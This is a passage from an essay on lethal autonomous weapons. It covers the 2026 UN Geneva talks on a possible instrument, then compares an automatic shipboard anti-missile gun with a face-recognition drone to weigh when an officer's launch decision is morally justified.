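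The experts' text of September 2026, which contains the new definition of these weapons, sets out elements of a possible international instrument. Their mandate required them to agree on these elements by consensus without deciding what kind of instrument they would form (UNODA, 2025). A government could therefore accept the elements and still oppose making them binding.

States took up that question at a review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press's summary of a Reuters report. Other press accounts differ, and Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, says Russia alone blocked formal negotiations. Before the conference, the United States had proposed spending five years drafting non-binding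 guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*.

Under the compromise, the experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. Supporters of a treaty could turn to the UN General Assembly, where 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a committee vote in October, Anews reports.

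An officer can recognize a reckless launch without a treaty. But he may find it harder to keep to strict limits if he expects the enemy to ignore them, and a treaty would reduce that pressure if each side could check that the other was complying.

### A gun at sea and a drone in a city

A warship's captain expects a missile attack and switches on an automatic gun. A missile that travels 300 metres a second and appears six kilometres away will arrive in 20 seconds, so a sailor who had to approve each shot could do little but press the button.

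The gun attacks only objects that fly low and fast towards the ship. This excludes airliners, because although some fly as fast as some missiles, they don't fly a few metres above the waves. Like Phalanx, the gun covers only the air around one ship, and the captain can turn it off when the danger has passed. Its makers can test it against target drones at sea. The captain still has to keep it off near busy airports and make sure that no fishing boat is in the line of fire. He can't stop an individual burst in time, but he is unlikely to learn anything in the seconds available that would change his mind.

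If these conditions hold, the launch argument is right about this case. The captain decided to shoot down anything that attacked his ship in a way that matches the description, so if an enemy pilot attacks that way, the captain has decided on that pilot's death too.

Suppose an officer sends a drone over a city for six hours to find and kill five enemy commanders, whom its software recognises by their faces. If it scans 50,000 other people and wrongly matches only 1 in 10,000 of them to a commander, it will pick out five wrong people. Even if it also finds all five commanders, half the people it picks out will be the wrong ones.

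As with any personality strike, even a correct match doesn't settle whether to attack the man at that moment, when he may be lying wounded or standing in a queue outside a bakery. The officer can't learn from tests on photographs of faces how the drone performs in crowds or against an enemy who tries to fool it.

A power to abort would help only if somebody watched the drone's camera. But that person would usually have enough time to look properly and decide on the attack himself. The drone could search for six hours and attack only after a person had approved the target. If the enemy jammed the connection, the drone would have to hold fire, and the commander might escape. His escape would be a real military loss, but letting the drone attack without approval would endanger the people in the street instead.

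The officer could make a launch easier to justify by narrowing the mission. Soldiers might identify one commander, follow him to an isolated building, confirm that he was alone and still fighting, and then send the drone in for two minutes. By then they would have found the target themselves, and the drone would have little left to select.
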